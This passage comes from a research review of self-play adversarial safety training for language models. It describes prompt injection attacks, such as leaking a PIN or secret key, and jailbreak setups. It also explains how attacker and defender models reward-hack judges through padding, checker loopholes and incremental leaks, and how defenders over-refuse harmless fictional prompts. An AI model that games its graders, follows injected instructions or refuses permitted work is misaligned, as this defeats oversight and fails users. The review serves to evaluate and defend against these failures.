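A benchmark with predefined labels removes one source of error, the judge's mistakes about whether a prompt is harmful. If a defender had learned to answer harmful prompts that WildGuard tends to label benign, the benchmark would still count those prompts as harmful.

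But the label describes only the prompt. A person or a classifier still has to judge whether the defender complied or refused in each new response. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* entry, a public record of past results, consists of such judgements, both human and automated. According to Appendix C of the Self-RedTeam paper, the evaluation cuts each answer to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and sends it to "the harmfulness or refusal classifier", which the passage doesn't name. The team ran its safety tests with Safety-Eval, a toolkit that *WildGuard*'s developers released alongside their classifier. This connection makes it important to know which classifier scored the four benchmarks, but it doesn't settle the question.

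The cut at 512 tokens also means that harmful content later in an answer can't affect the score. The same cut applies before and after training, so it creates a false gain only if training pushed harmful content past it. Re-scoring the full answers would be an easy check.

This argument also conflicts with the one about training with a different judge. The 11 measures used in that argument include these four benchmarks, which account for four of the eight improvements. If WildGuard scored the four benchmarks, they aren't free of guard models. If it didn't, the evidence for the cross-judge result is four improvements, one tie and one slight decline.

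Liu and colleagues write that Self-RedTeam improved on all four benchmarks. It did for the three ordinary Qwen2.5 models, but the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B's rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%. Except for DAN, the harmful prompts in these benchmarks are plain requests. Refusals of plain requests are comparatively easy to recognise, so these scores are probably fairly accurate. But the models already handled most of these prompts, so they had little room to improve. On XSTest, for example, Qwen2.5 14B's rate of safe responses rose from 89.0% to 91.5%, or five more prompts out of 200. DAN left more room for improvement, and the same model's rate of harmful responses on it fell from 21.7% to 10.6%.

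The three arguments make it unlikely that all of Self-RedTeam's improvement came from mistakes specific to WildGuard. They can't establish how much of the improvement was real, because all three rely on automatic verdicts about the responses, and none includes human labels for the same defender before and after training.

### When the reward and the result share a score

CHASE has less separation between training and testing. Markasserithodi and colleagues report that their defender cut the average StrongREJECT score by 43.2% over five attack methods and two sets of requests. The attacker's reward uses the same score as its bypass score, which is 0 for a refusal and otherwise depends on how specific and convincing the response is. After an initial stage of reinforcement learning, the team also sampled many responses to each attack, kept those that StrongREJECT's detector classified as refusals,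 and trained the defender to imitate the best of them. A response wrongly classified as a refusal could therefore become a training example, and similar responses would then score 0 in the evaluation.

The published refusal rates allow an estimate of how much of the 43.2% cut in the score came from extra refusals. Averaged over the ten tests, the share of refused attacks rose from 33% to 51.5%. If the remaining answers had stayed as convincing and specific as before, the score would have fallen by about 28%, so extra refusals account for roughly two thirds of the cut. The rest came from lower ratings for answers that weren't refusals. Against PAIR on requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of misuse requests, the refusal rate stayed at 11%, and the whole 19.9% cut came from lower ratings.

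People can check fairly easily whether a response that StrongREJECT calls a refusal really is one. It is harder to confirm that an answer has become less useful to an attacker. However, training did not reward the defender for vaguer answers, so it is less likely to have learned to write them just to raise its score.

The team also used a separate judge, the Llama 3 70B model that JailbreakBench specifies. With this judge, the attack success rate was 0% for plain requests and for PAIR and GCG prompts transferred from attacks on other models, but 27.8% for hand-written role-play prompts.

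The three zeros from an independent judge don't show how much training helped, because the paper gives no figures for the untrained model on these tests. It does note that the base model already refuses plain harmful requests. The transferred prompts are also a much weaker test than a live attack, and using a held-out judge doesn't make up for that. When PAIR ran against the CHASE defender and could revise its prompts, the defender refused only 11% of the time on JailbreakBench requests, and its StrongREJECT score was 0.565. The judges differed too, but a gap this wide probably has more to do with the difference between stored and live attacks.

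Another experiment in CHASE shows how much the choice of attack matters. The team trained a second defender in the same way, but on stored PAIR attacks instead of prompts from CHASE's own attacker. The table gives the change in StrongREJECT score on requests from BeaverTails, the dataset that also supplied training seeds.

| Test attack | Defender trained on PAIR | CHASE defender |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | −87.3% | −28.3% |
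| TAP, a tree search over prompts | −9.2% | −46.1% |
| AutoDAN | −12.8% | −50.8% |
| PAP, which uses persuasion | +1.1% | −48.9% |

If tested only on PAIR, the PAIR-trained defender would have appeared to nearly solve the problem. The CHASE defender generalised much better, except on JailbreakBench requests translated into languages with little training data, where its refusals fell from 92% to 77% and its StrongREJECT score rose from 0.040 to 0.115.

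The defender also became less helpful. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to everyday and technical questions out of 10, its score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, mostly because it did worse on questions that need reasoning. It refused none of 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, but answered only 44.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues found that the same base model answered 92.4% of them before any safety training, though the two teams may have counted refusals differently.

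The Alpaca test was too easy to reveal the problem, because its prompts contain little that resembles an attack and the second stage of CHASE's training used helpful answers to other Alpaca prompts. On XSTest, the defender answered 96% of questions about the privacy of public figures but only 8% of harmless questions set in games or fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues consider this trade-off acceptable because so many real attacks use fiction and role-play. A deployer might agree, but a defender that refuses fictional prompts in general will have a lower ASR against any attack that relies on fiction, even if it is no better at recognising harmful requests. This can happen without any mistake by the judge, so only tests on harmless prompts can reveal it.

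### Early against late checkpoints

Another way to look for progress is to match saved copies of both players against each other, as in the MAGIC study. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as calendars or search engines. The attacker writes a complete task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the data the tools return. The defender tries to do the legitimate part of the task without being led into a harmful action. Both players start from Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3.8-27B judges safety and task completion separately.

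The team matched attackers and defenders from different stages on 100 seeds kept out of training. The final attacker succeeded against the untrained defender 92.59% of the time, compared with 55.81% for the attacker before joint training. The final defender lowered the final attacker's success rate to 49.82%. Attackers and defenders from later stages did better against every opponent.

Such a matrix can show progress that the training curve does not. By holding one player fixed, Wang and colleagues show that each player adapted in ways that also worked against earlier and later versions of its opponent. The matrix would also have shown if an attacker had got worse with training, as MAGIC's did.

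Testing early and late versions of each player against each other can't show that the judge was right, because reward hacking can produce the same pattern of improvement. Suppose that the agent never does anything harmful. The attacker learns to fill its tasks with alarming text, which raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 10% to 60%. The defender then learns a more careful tone that halves the rate. The measured attack success rate would be 10% for the early defender against the early attacker and 60% against the late one. For the late defender, the rates would be 5% and 30%. Each player would seem to have improved against every version of the other, even though no attack had succeeded.

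Testing the attacker on other models doesn't entirely rule out the possibility that its gains come from misleading the judge. Wang and colleagues' final attacker also raised the attack success rate from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5 and from 43.7% to 80.7% against Llama 3.3 70B, which makes overfitting to one defender unlikely. But if the alarming text in a task is enough to mislead the judge, it may do so whichever model performs the task.

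The better evidence for AgentSafeEvo comes from benchmarks with their own attacks and measures. On AgentDojo, which tests agents that encounter malicious instructions in their data, the attack success rate fell from 22.2% to 6.2%, while the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack rose from 53.6% to 66.5%. A defender trained against a frozen attacker reached an attack success rate of 6.7%, so most of that drop did not require an evolving attacker.

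The saved interactions from a checkpoint matrix are useful for validating the judge. A team can give a sample from each cell to human labellers and check whether the judge's error rate changes as the attacker or the defender trains.

### A test protocol

Each test above misses something that another covers. A team could combine them into one protocol for any self-play defender if it makes a few decisions before training starts.

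1. Choose a held-out judge and a fixed set of test prompts.

The held-out judge should come from a different developer than the training judge and make different mistakes on responses to attacks, which the team can check on a small set of human labels. The team must not use it to give rewards. They should also avoid using it to pick the best checkpoint or tune the reward sizes, because choosing the top scorer among many candidates mildly optimises against the judge. The test prompts should include both harmful and harmless requests, with plain and disguised versions of each. The team saves a checkpoint at regular intervals during training, such as every 50 steps, and runs every checkpoint on the same prompts.

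2. Have people label responses that earned high rewards, without telling them the judge's verdict or the checkpoint.

The defender earns high reward mostly on responses the judge passed as safe, and the attacker mostly on responses it flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a workable labelling procedure. Its outside labellers first had to pass a ten-example quiz, and the researchers reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions. The labellers read the original request instead of the attacker's version, but for self-play they should read both, since intent drift is visible only when the two are compared. The study labelled only flagged responses, whereas a self-play sample has to include passed ones too.

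A team needs to label about 370 responses per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 6% in the share of responses passed by the judge that contain harmful content. Five checkpoints would take about 1,850 labels, or about 15 hours at half a minute each. Using two labellers per response would double that time, and technical subjects would need experts and more time. The total would still be a small fraction of the hundreds of hours needed to label a whole run.

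3. Plot the judged and the true rate of harmful responses over training.

Let q be the share of responses that the judge flags, P the share of flagged responses that people confirm as harmful, and M the share of passed responses that people find harmful. The estimated true rate is

qP + (1 − q)M.

The correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses only the first term, which can flatter a defender, as these invented numbers show.

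| Checkpoint | Judged rate q | Confirmed among flagged, P | Harmful among passed, M | First term only | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 90% | 5% | 36% | 39% |
| Late | 10% | 50% | 25% | 5% | 27.5% |

The judged rate falls by three quarters, but the true rate falls by less than a third. Correcting the judged rate only for false alarms makes the improvement look even larger. If the team plots both rates for all the checkpoints, it can find where they separate and stop training there. The plot should also include the held-out judge's rate. If that rate follows the human estimate, the team can use it for checkpoints between the ones people labelled. If it follows the training judge instead, the two judges probably share the mistakes that training exploited.

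4. Attack the finished defender with methods that played no part in training.

These attacks should run live against the frozen defender, with enough attempts to adapt to it. At least one should come from a newly trained attacker, since the original run may have narrowed its attackers' strategies along with the defender's. To look directly for reward hacking, the team could reward this new attacker only when the held-out judge labels a response harmful and the training judge labels it safe. The attacker would then search for failures that the original reward ignored, but it would also find the held-out judge's false alarms, so people have to confirm its successes. It is just as important to run the same attacks on the untrained model, because without that baseline an ASR of 0% or 27.8% doesn't measure the effect of training.

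5. Measure how the defender treats harmless requests.

To test for over-refusal, the team needs harmless prompts that mention dangerous subjects, use fiction or look like attacks. CHASE's results on Alpaca and XSTest show that ordinary instructions are not enough. The team should report results by prompt type, since an average can hide near-total refusal in one category. People should also read a sample of the answers that the refusal detector counts as compliance, to find evasive replies and compare their quality with the untrained model's answers to the same prompts. If the defender's true rate of harmful responses has fallen but it now refuses half of the harmless requests in some category, users will have a worse model even if the judge was right every time.

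## Changing the judge or replacing it with checks

Held-out judges and human labels can reveal that a player has exploited the judge, but by then training has already rewarded the exploit. To try to prevent this, some designers keep a model as the judge but have it compare responses instead of scoring them, train it alongside the players, or combine its vote with those of other judges. Others limit how far the players can move from their starting behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-Red uses a program instead of a judge model for many of its tasks.

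### Comparing two responses instead of scoring one

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe AdvGame, a system they built at Meta that trains a separate attacker and defender at the same time. Its judge compares two responses. They argue that language models are unreliable at scoring a single response but better at choosing between two.

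1. The attacker rewrites a seed twice.
2. The judge decides whether each rewrite is faithful to the seed.
3. The defender writes two responses to each faithful rewrite, and the judge picks the better one. On a benign seed, the better response is the more compliant one. On a harmful seed, it is the one that deflects better, which means giving the user safe, related information instead of what they asked for.
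4. The judge compares the two winning responses to decide which rewrite was the better attack. An unfaithful rewrite always loses to a faithful one.
5. The program makes the winners more likely and the losers less likely.

The update uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l to a prompt x, the loss is

−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

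Here π is a response's probability under the model in training, π_ref is its probability under the starting model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model favours the winner over the loser more than the starting model did. A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model, and AdvGame sets β to 0.1.

In AdvGame, the judge's criterion depends on the seed's class, which comes from the dataset, so the attacker can't change the criterion by disguising a prompt. MAGIC's refusal reward has the same advantage, but AdvGame also discards a harmless rewrite of a harmful seed if the judge recognises that it is unfaithful to the seed. If the judge misses this, AdvGame, like MAGIC, teaches the defender not to answer harmless questions.

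When a judge compares two responses, one wins even if both are harmful. Any consistent bias in the judge is also still exploitable. If the judge tends to overlook harm in padded responses, a padded response will usually beat an equally harmful one without padding.

### Rewards that are not exact opposites

Paulus and colleagues also object to the zero-sum reward because they think it makes the attacker's task too easy. Gibberish is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer, so in a zero-sum game the attacker could win by confusing the defender into producing it. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful seed or deflects a benign one.

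The table shows the difference for a harmful seed, with invented scores out of 10.

| Defender's response | Deflection score, which the defender wants to raise | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Compliance score, which AdvGame's attacker wants to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe redirection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Plain refusal | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful compliance | 0 | 0 | 9 |

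With the zero-sum reward, gibberish is almost as good for the attacker as harmful compliance, while in AdvGame it is worth nothing. Self-RedTeam's rewards fall in between. With both reward sizes set to 1, gibberish in reply to a harmful prompt would earn the attacker 0, halfway between a refusal (−2) and harmful compliance (+2).

This is a good argument, but Paulus and colleagues don't report a zero-sum version of AdvGame, so it isn't clear how much the change matters in practice.

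Dropping the zero-sum reward also lets both players gain from the same response. AdvGame's published instructions tell the judge to give a plain refusal 3 to 5 points for deflection, and a response that leaks "minor operational details while staying informative" 6 or 7. The leak would probably also earn the attacker some credit for compliance. Both players would then score better than with a refusal, even though the judge followed its instructions. A full deflection scores 8 to 10, so the defender is still rewarded for improving. But if one of its two responses is a refusal and the other leaks a little, training favours the leak.

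### What the pairwise ablation measured

To test whether comparison helps, Paulus and colleagues trained another defender with a judge that scored each response separately. The program treated the higher-scoring response as the winner. The pairwise judge is similar, because its published instructions also ask for a score for each response, but it reads both responses before scoring them.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B. The first three columns of figures show rates of harmful responses, as judged by GPT-4o, which was not used to compute rewards in training. The last column shows the score on Arena-Hard, where a model judges answers to difficult everyday requests.

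| Version | HarmBench, disguised prompts | WildJailbreak, disguised prompts | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Responses scored separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| Attacker not trained to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| No averaging of recent models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

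Scoring the responses separately made the defender worse on every measure, yet its reward curves on validation prompts looked better than the full version's. Paulus and colleagues take this as support for the idea that separate scores are easier to exploit. They note that the rewards aren't directly comparable because they came from different judges, and they don't claim that the result holds universally.

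The ablation measured benchmark scores, not reward hacking. The defender trained on separate scores was still much safer than the untrained model, so the table doesn't show its reward rising while its safety fell. It shows a smaller improvement, which a noisier judge could also cause without either player exploiting it. The last row shows that a change unrelated to the judge can also cause a large drop. That version kept the pairwise judge but generated its training responses with the current model instead of a running average of recent ones, and it did worse than the separate-score version on all three safety tests.

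Human labels from several stages of both runs could show whether exploitation grew faster with separate scores.

Pairwise judging was less clearly an improvement with another training algorithm, GRPO. It gave better safety results but noticeably lower general usefulness, so Paulus and colleagues used separate scores for their main GRPO results. They also suspect that a smaller judge is easier to exploit, because training with a 7-billion-parameter judge produced higher rewards than training with a 32-billion-parameter one. Here again, the two judges may simply score differently, which could also explain the higher rewards.

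Full AdvGame does make some live attacks less successful. On Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and TAP's from 48.8% to 10.0%. GCG still succeeded 25.3% of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam's defender. Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame for attacks in ordinary language, but GCG uses character strings that aren't ordinary language.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B were less balanced. The share of harmless prompts resembling attacks that it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen's fell from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weaker attacker that covers too few kinds of harmless prompt. Rewrites that the judge wrongly accepts as faithful could have the same effect.

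### A judge that trains with the players

AdvGame's judge stays the same throughout training, but *TriPlay-RL* also trains its judge, the evaluator. The evaluator sorts responses into three classes, and the defender earns −1 for unsafe content, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for safe, useful guidance. In each cycle, the attacker trains for 200 steps, the defender for 50 and the evaluator for 50.

A judge that learned from its own verdicts could drift along with the players. TriPlay-RL guards against this by taking the evaluator's training labels from other models. Several safety models of different kinds vote on whether each response is safe, and another group separates refusals from useful guidance. Because the evaluator learns to match these labels, neither player's reward pushes it toward leniency.

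The evaluator is trained on responses from the players' own contests. If the defender finds a harmful style that misleads the evaluator but not the voters, the next evaluator update should reduce the problem. Until then, the defender is still rewarded for using that style. If the style misleads most of the voters, they label it safe and the evaluator learns their mistake.

Because useful guidance is rewarded, the defender can gain reward from such mistakes. Suppose the evaluator labels harmful responses in some style as safe guidance with probability p and otherwise catches them. These responses earn an average of 2p − 1, while a refusal earns 0. The defender therefore earns more by complying harmfully than by refusing whenever the evaluator misses more than half of the harmful responses in that style. A safe redirection would earn even more, but the defender might find the harmful style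 first.

The team tested the evaluators on 3,000 responses before and after training. Accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 54.9% to 64.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 97.0% to 98.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The paper doesn't explain why the largest model was so far ahead before training. It also doesn't break down the errors by type, which matters because confusing a refusal with safe guidance does much less damage than missing harm.

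This test doesn't show how the evaluators handle responses shaped by training. The team had Qwen3-8B write safe, harmful and refusing responses, then kept only those that a second system labeled as the intended class. This filtering removes many of the ambiguous responses that a judge is most likely to get wrong.

*TriPlay-RL* claims strong resistance to reward hacking but doesn't test it. The attack success rate against its 14-billion-parameter defender on JailbreakBench fell from 31.5% to 4.6%, but the paper doesn't compare this with an otherwise identical run that kept the evaluator frozen. It also warns that evaluation errors may grow over repeated cycles.

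### Panels of judges

TriPlay-RL uses its panel to train the judge, but a panel can also supply the reward directly. The rule for combining the verdicts then determines which player benefits from the remaining mistakes. The table assumes that three judges make independent errors, and that each misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

| A response counts as harmful if | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
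|---|---|---|
| Any judge flags it | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| At least two judges flag it | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three judges flag it | 27.1% | 0.01% |

If a flag from any one of the three judges is enough, the defender must mislead all three to hide a harmful response, but the attacker can win by misleading just one. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but it lets the defender avoid a penalty by misleading a single judge. A majority vote produces fewer false alarms than the first rule and misses less harm than the second. A designer could also reward the attacker only when all three judges flag a response and penalise the defender when any of them does, though the game would then no longer be zero-sum.

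These figures are too optimistic because real judges share mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues found. Training can also make the overlap worse. Under a majority vote, a misleading response earns the full reward only if it fools at least two judges, and otherwise earns nothing, so the players would learn whichever shared mistakes they found.

A panel is still useful if the players' early outputs rarely trigger the mistakes its judges share. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model produces, and a style that misleads two judges should be harder to find by chance than one that misleads a single judge. But this protection weakens over a long run, because an attacker that keeps varying its prompts has more chances to find a style that misleads the whole panel.

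### Limits on how far training can go

Many training methods penalize the model for moving away from the starting model, to keep its responses within the range where the judge works well. The starting model may produce few responses that exploit the judge, and the penalty grows as training makes a rare response more common.

The derivation in Paulus and colleagues makes it possible to calculate how strong this protection is. Let P be the probability that the judge prefers response A to response B. At the exact solution of the defender's problem, training has multiplied the odds of writing A instead of B by

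(P / (1 − P))^(1/β).

If the judge wrongly preferred a padded harmful response to a refusal 60% of the time, training to the exact solution with AdvGame's β of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the padded response by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the judge preferred it 90% of the time, the factor would be about 3.5 billion. With β at 1, the factors would be only 1.5 and 9. However, real training stops well short of the exact solution, and AdvGame's runs ended after at most 1,000 steps or 48 hours.

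A stronger penalty reduces the effect of the judge's correct preferences as much as that of its mistakes. It works best when the correct behaviour is already common in the starting model and the exploit is rare. If the starting model is an abliterated one that complies with nearly every harmful request, a strong penalty would mostly preserve that compliance.

The paper also tests identity preference optimisation (IPO), an alternative to DPO whose standard loss limits how much any preference can change the model. With β at 0.1, even if the judge always prefers response A, training can multiply A's odds by only about 148. AdvGame's IPO and DPO versions did about equally well. Both had a harmful-response rate of 4.7% on HarmBench, and on WildJailbreak the rates were 7.8% for IPO and 8.5% for DPO. If over-optimisation had been a serious problem for the DPO version, the gap might have been wider.

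Averaging recent models also slows the players, and it had the largest effect in the earlier table. But with GRPO, generating responses with the averaged model instead raised the rate of harmful responses from 22.3% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak and from 31.7% to 63.7% on DAN. Averaging therefore seems to affect how stable a particular algorithm is, and these results don't support it as a general defence against reward hacking.

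Early stopping is a cruder limit, and it needs a signal from outside the game to show when to stop. In self-play, the two players may also need to stop at different times. The attacker gains more from exploiting false alarms as the defender gets safer, so a team might freeze the attacker, or return to an earlier version of it, while the defender still has more to learn.

Neither Paulus and colleagues nor *TriPlay-RL* reports results for different penalty strengths, or for a run stopped early because the judge had diverged from human labels. TriPlay-RL's penalty weight is 0.01, which can't be compared with AdvGame's because their rewards are on different scales. These papers therefore give good reasons to limit optimisation, but little evidence of how much doing so reduces hacking in self-play.

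### How GPT-Red checks an attack

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that makes a model follow instructions it should ignore. In a direct injection, the attacker uses a chat message to try to override instructions from someone with more authority, such as the developer. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else.

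OpenAI started from GPT-5.5. According to the *GPT-Red* paper, it used about as much computation as it did for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. In each round, the program draws a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside address. The attacker may edit only one tool response or a few unprotected files. It can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack.

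Programs then check many of the outcomes. In the direct tasks, for example, they test whether the defender revealed a PIN, replaced text correctly or produced data in the required format. In the indirect tasks, the attacker earns reward if it achieves its goal within the rules, while the defender has to ignore the malicious instructions and complete its original task. A defender that refused everything would not complete the task, so this part of the reward doesn't need a refusal detector.

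An attack that breaks the rules earns 0. A mix of programs and language models checks for violations, such as text that is too long or doesn't fit the format of the tool response. The paper says the score of 0 punishes invalid attacks, but whether it does depends on what a valid attack earns when it fails, which the paper doesn't specify. If failure also earns 0, the attacker loses nothing by submitting an invalid attack instead of a failed one. If failure earns −1, an attacker facing a very strong defender would do better to submit invalid attacks on purpose.

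GPT-Red also trains against many defenders at once. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled into a narrow range of strategies. The team later trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and tried each attack that worked on one defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each defender.

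In *TriPlay-RL*, an attacker trained without an evolving defender or a diversity penalty succeeded 98.2% of the time against one Llama-based model and, according to the results table, 0.2% of the time against another. Using many defenders makes this kind of overfitting less likely, but it doesn't help with a mistake in the scoring, because an attack that misleads the scorer can earn reward against all of the defenders.

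### Why prompt injection suits a program

A verifiable reward is one that a program computes from what happened, without a model judging the result. It suits prompt injection because the designers decide in advance what the attack must achieve. If the goal is to reveal a secret PIN, the program can look for the digits the designers chose. If the goal is to delete a directory, the program can check whether the directory still exists.

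Whether an action counts as a failure also depends mainly on where the instruction came from. Sending a file to an outside address is fine if the user requested it, but it is a security failure if the instruction came from a web page. The designers know the source of each instruction, so they don't need a model to decide whether the action is harmful in general.

Harmful content leaves no comparable record, and judging it can take an expert. A program that searches for dangerous words would flag safety advice and miss harmful advice written in ordinary language.

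Programs also can't be persuaded. If the defender reveals a PIN, a search for it will succeed however much harmless text surrounds it, so the padding that misled WildGuard in Eiras and colleagues' test would make no difference.

But attackers can exploit a program's mistakes too, which is reward hacking even though no model judges the result. In one example from the *GPT-Red* paper, the defender had instructions never to output certain symbols. The attacker asked it to reply in another language, and the checking program counted that language's ordinary characters as a violation. The paper describes such ambiguous cases as common tricks of its attackers.

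A program can also miss a real leak. GPT-Red, for example, learned to find a PIN by narrowing down the possibilities over repeated queries. A check that looked only for the complete PIN in a single reply could miss such a leak.

These mistakes are easier to correct than a judge's because a developer can read the rule, fix it and rerun it on every saved response, with the same result each time. But a faulty rule is also wrong every time the same case occurs, so an attacker that finds the fault can keep winning with it until someone fixes the rule.

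### Where GPT-Red still needs a judge

GPT-Red still uses some language-model judges. A model has to grade some of the rules in its prompt-injection tasks, and the tool for testing drafts can return feedback from judge models. The attacker can therefore adapt to a judge within a single attempt, as well as over the course of training.

In its jailbreak tasks, the attacker tries to get the defender to produce harmful content that it would normally refuse to give. A rubric scores how close the defender's response is to a maximally harmful answer. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it.

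*GPT-Red* adds two filters to prevent reward hacking. One rejects attacks that contain the disallowed material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. This addresses a loophole in CHASE, where an attacker can be rewarded for material it supplied itself. The other rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user, which should exclude strange text that works only because it confuses the defender or the judge.

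Both filters examine the attack, not the response. If the defender gives a convincing but false answer to a plausible request, the attack passes both filters and the rubric may still give it a high score. The second filter could also reject real attacks that look odd. The paper gives no error rates for the rubric or the filters.

These cases are hard to check from outside. In one published example, the attacker's goal is to obtain instructions for a chemical weapon, but it asks for help with a harmless fictional product instead. OpenAI sensibly withholds the response because it contains harmful text, so readers can't tell whether the chemistry would have helped to make the weapon or only sounded technical.

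OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak test that scores responses by whether they "meaningfully facilitate harm". This is a better criterion than whether a response sounds harmful, but applying it still takes judgement. The card separately forecasts how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break content rules in ordinary use, and warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. It estimates that 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would violate the harassment policy. At that rate, a judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless turns would flag about 100 of them for every 9 real violations.

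### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, then tested the model in several ways. The table combines results from the paper and OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Strong attacks, datasets and types of task kept out of training | Resisted more than 50% in each test, and up to 89% |
| GPT-Red attacking live in scenarios from a public competition | Attack success rate below 4% |
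| Injected text that imitates the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Attacks written by people for the same competition | Resisted 100%, after the correction of one grading error |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Failed on 0.05% |

The improvement on imitated reasoning is too large for ordinary grading noise to explain. The held-out tests are also demanding, because the team trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks, tested it on the stronger half, and kept all agentic coding tasks out of the robustness training.

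The 0.05% figure is an average over attempts, so an attacker who keeps trying has a higher chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt were independent, that chance would be about 39% over 1,000 tries. OpenAI points out that its live competition test leaves out the additional safeguards around its products, and those safeguards should make real attacks harder.

GPT-5.6 was also both trained and tested on attacks from GPT-Red, so its low failure rate against GPT-Red partly measures how well it learned to resist a familiar opponent. The human-written attacks are more independent, but they are a fixed set that their writers could not adapt to GPT-5.6. A newly trained attacker with a different scoring method would be a harder test.

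The automatic grader recorded one success against GPT-5.6 among the human-written attacks, but human inspection found that the attack had failed. When real successes are rare, we would expect most recorded successes to be false alarms like this one. The paper doesn't mention a similar inspection of the attacks marked as failures, and checking only the recorded successes can raise the robustness score but never lower it.

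The *GPT-Red* paper acknowledges that its evaluations contain label noise, ambiguous cases or reward noise, which sometimes prevent any model from scoring 100%. Part of the remaining failure rate on the held-out tests may therefore be grading error. But noise can also hide real failures, so the true robustness isn't necessarily higher than reported.

### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it. This makes sense, but it prevents other researchers from running GPT-Red on other models or measuring how many of its successes are real. The paper says the validity checks are highly effective, based on the team's qualitative assessment, but gives no figures. Outside readers also can't tell how much of the training reward came from programs and how much from model judges.

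The effect of GPT-Red on GPT-5.6 is hard to isolate as well. GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in more than its robustness training, and OpenAI doesn't report a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The older models aren't a clean baseline either, because OpenAI trained some of them on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. This began with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

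In the paper's controlled experiment with a smaller model, training against an evolving attacker produced a more robust defender than training against a frozen one. This is better evidence for self-play than the comparison between product generations. But both conditions used OpenAI's own tasks and scoring, so the experiment can't rule out scoring mistakes.

Over-refusal is another gap. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* says that the company tested for it on tasks it designed itself and that normal capabilities were unaffected, but it gives no numbers. In the indirect tasks, the defender must also finish the user's work, which gives some protection against over-refusal. The jailbreak rubric as described gives the defender no similar reason to stay helpful. The paper also says that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, so its results provide the weakest evidence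 where the reward depends most on a judge.
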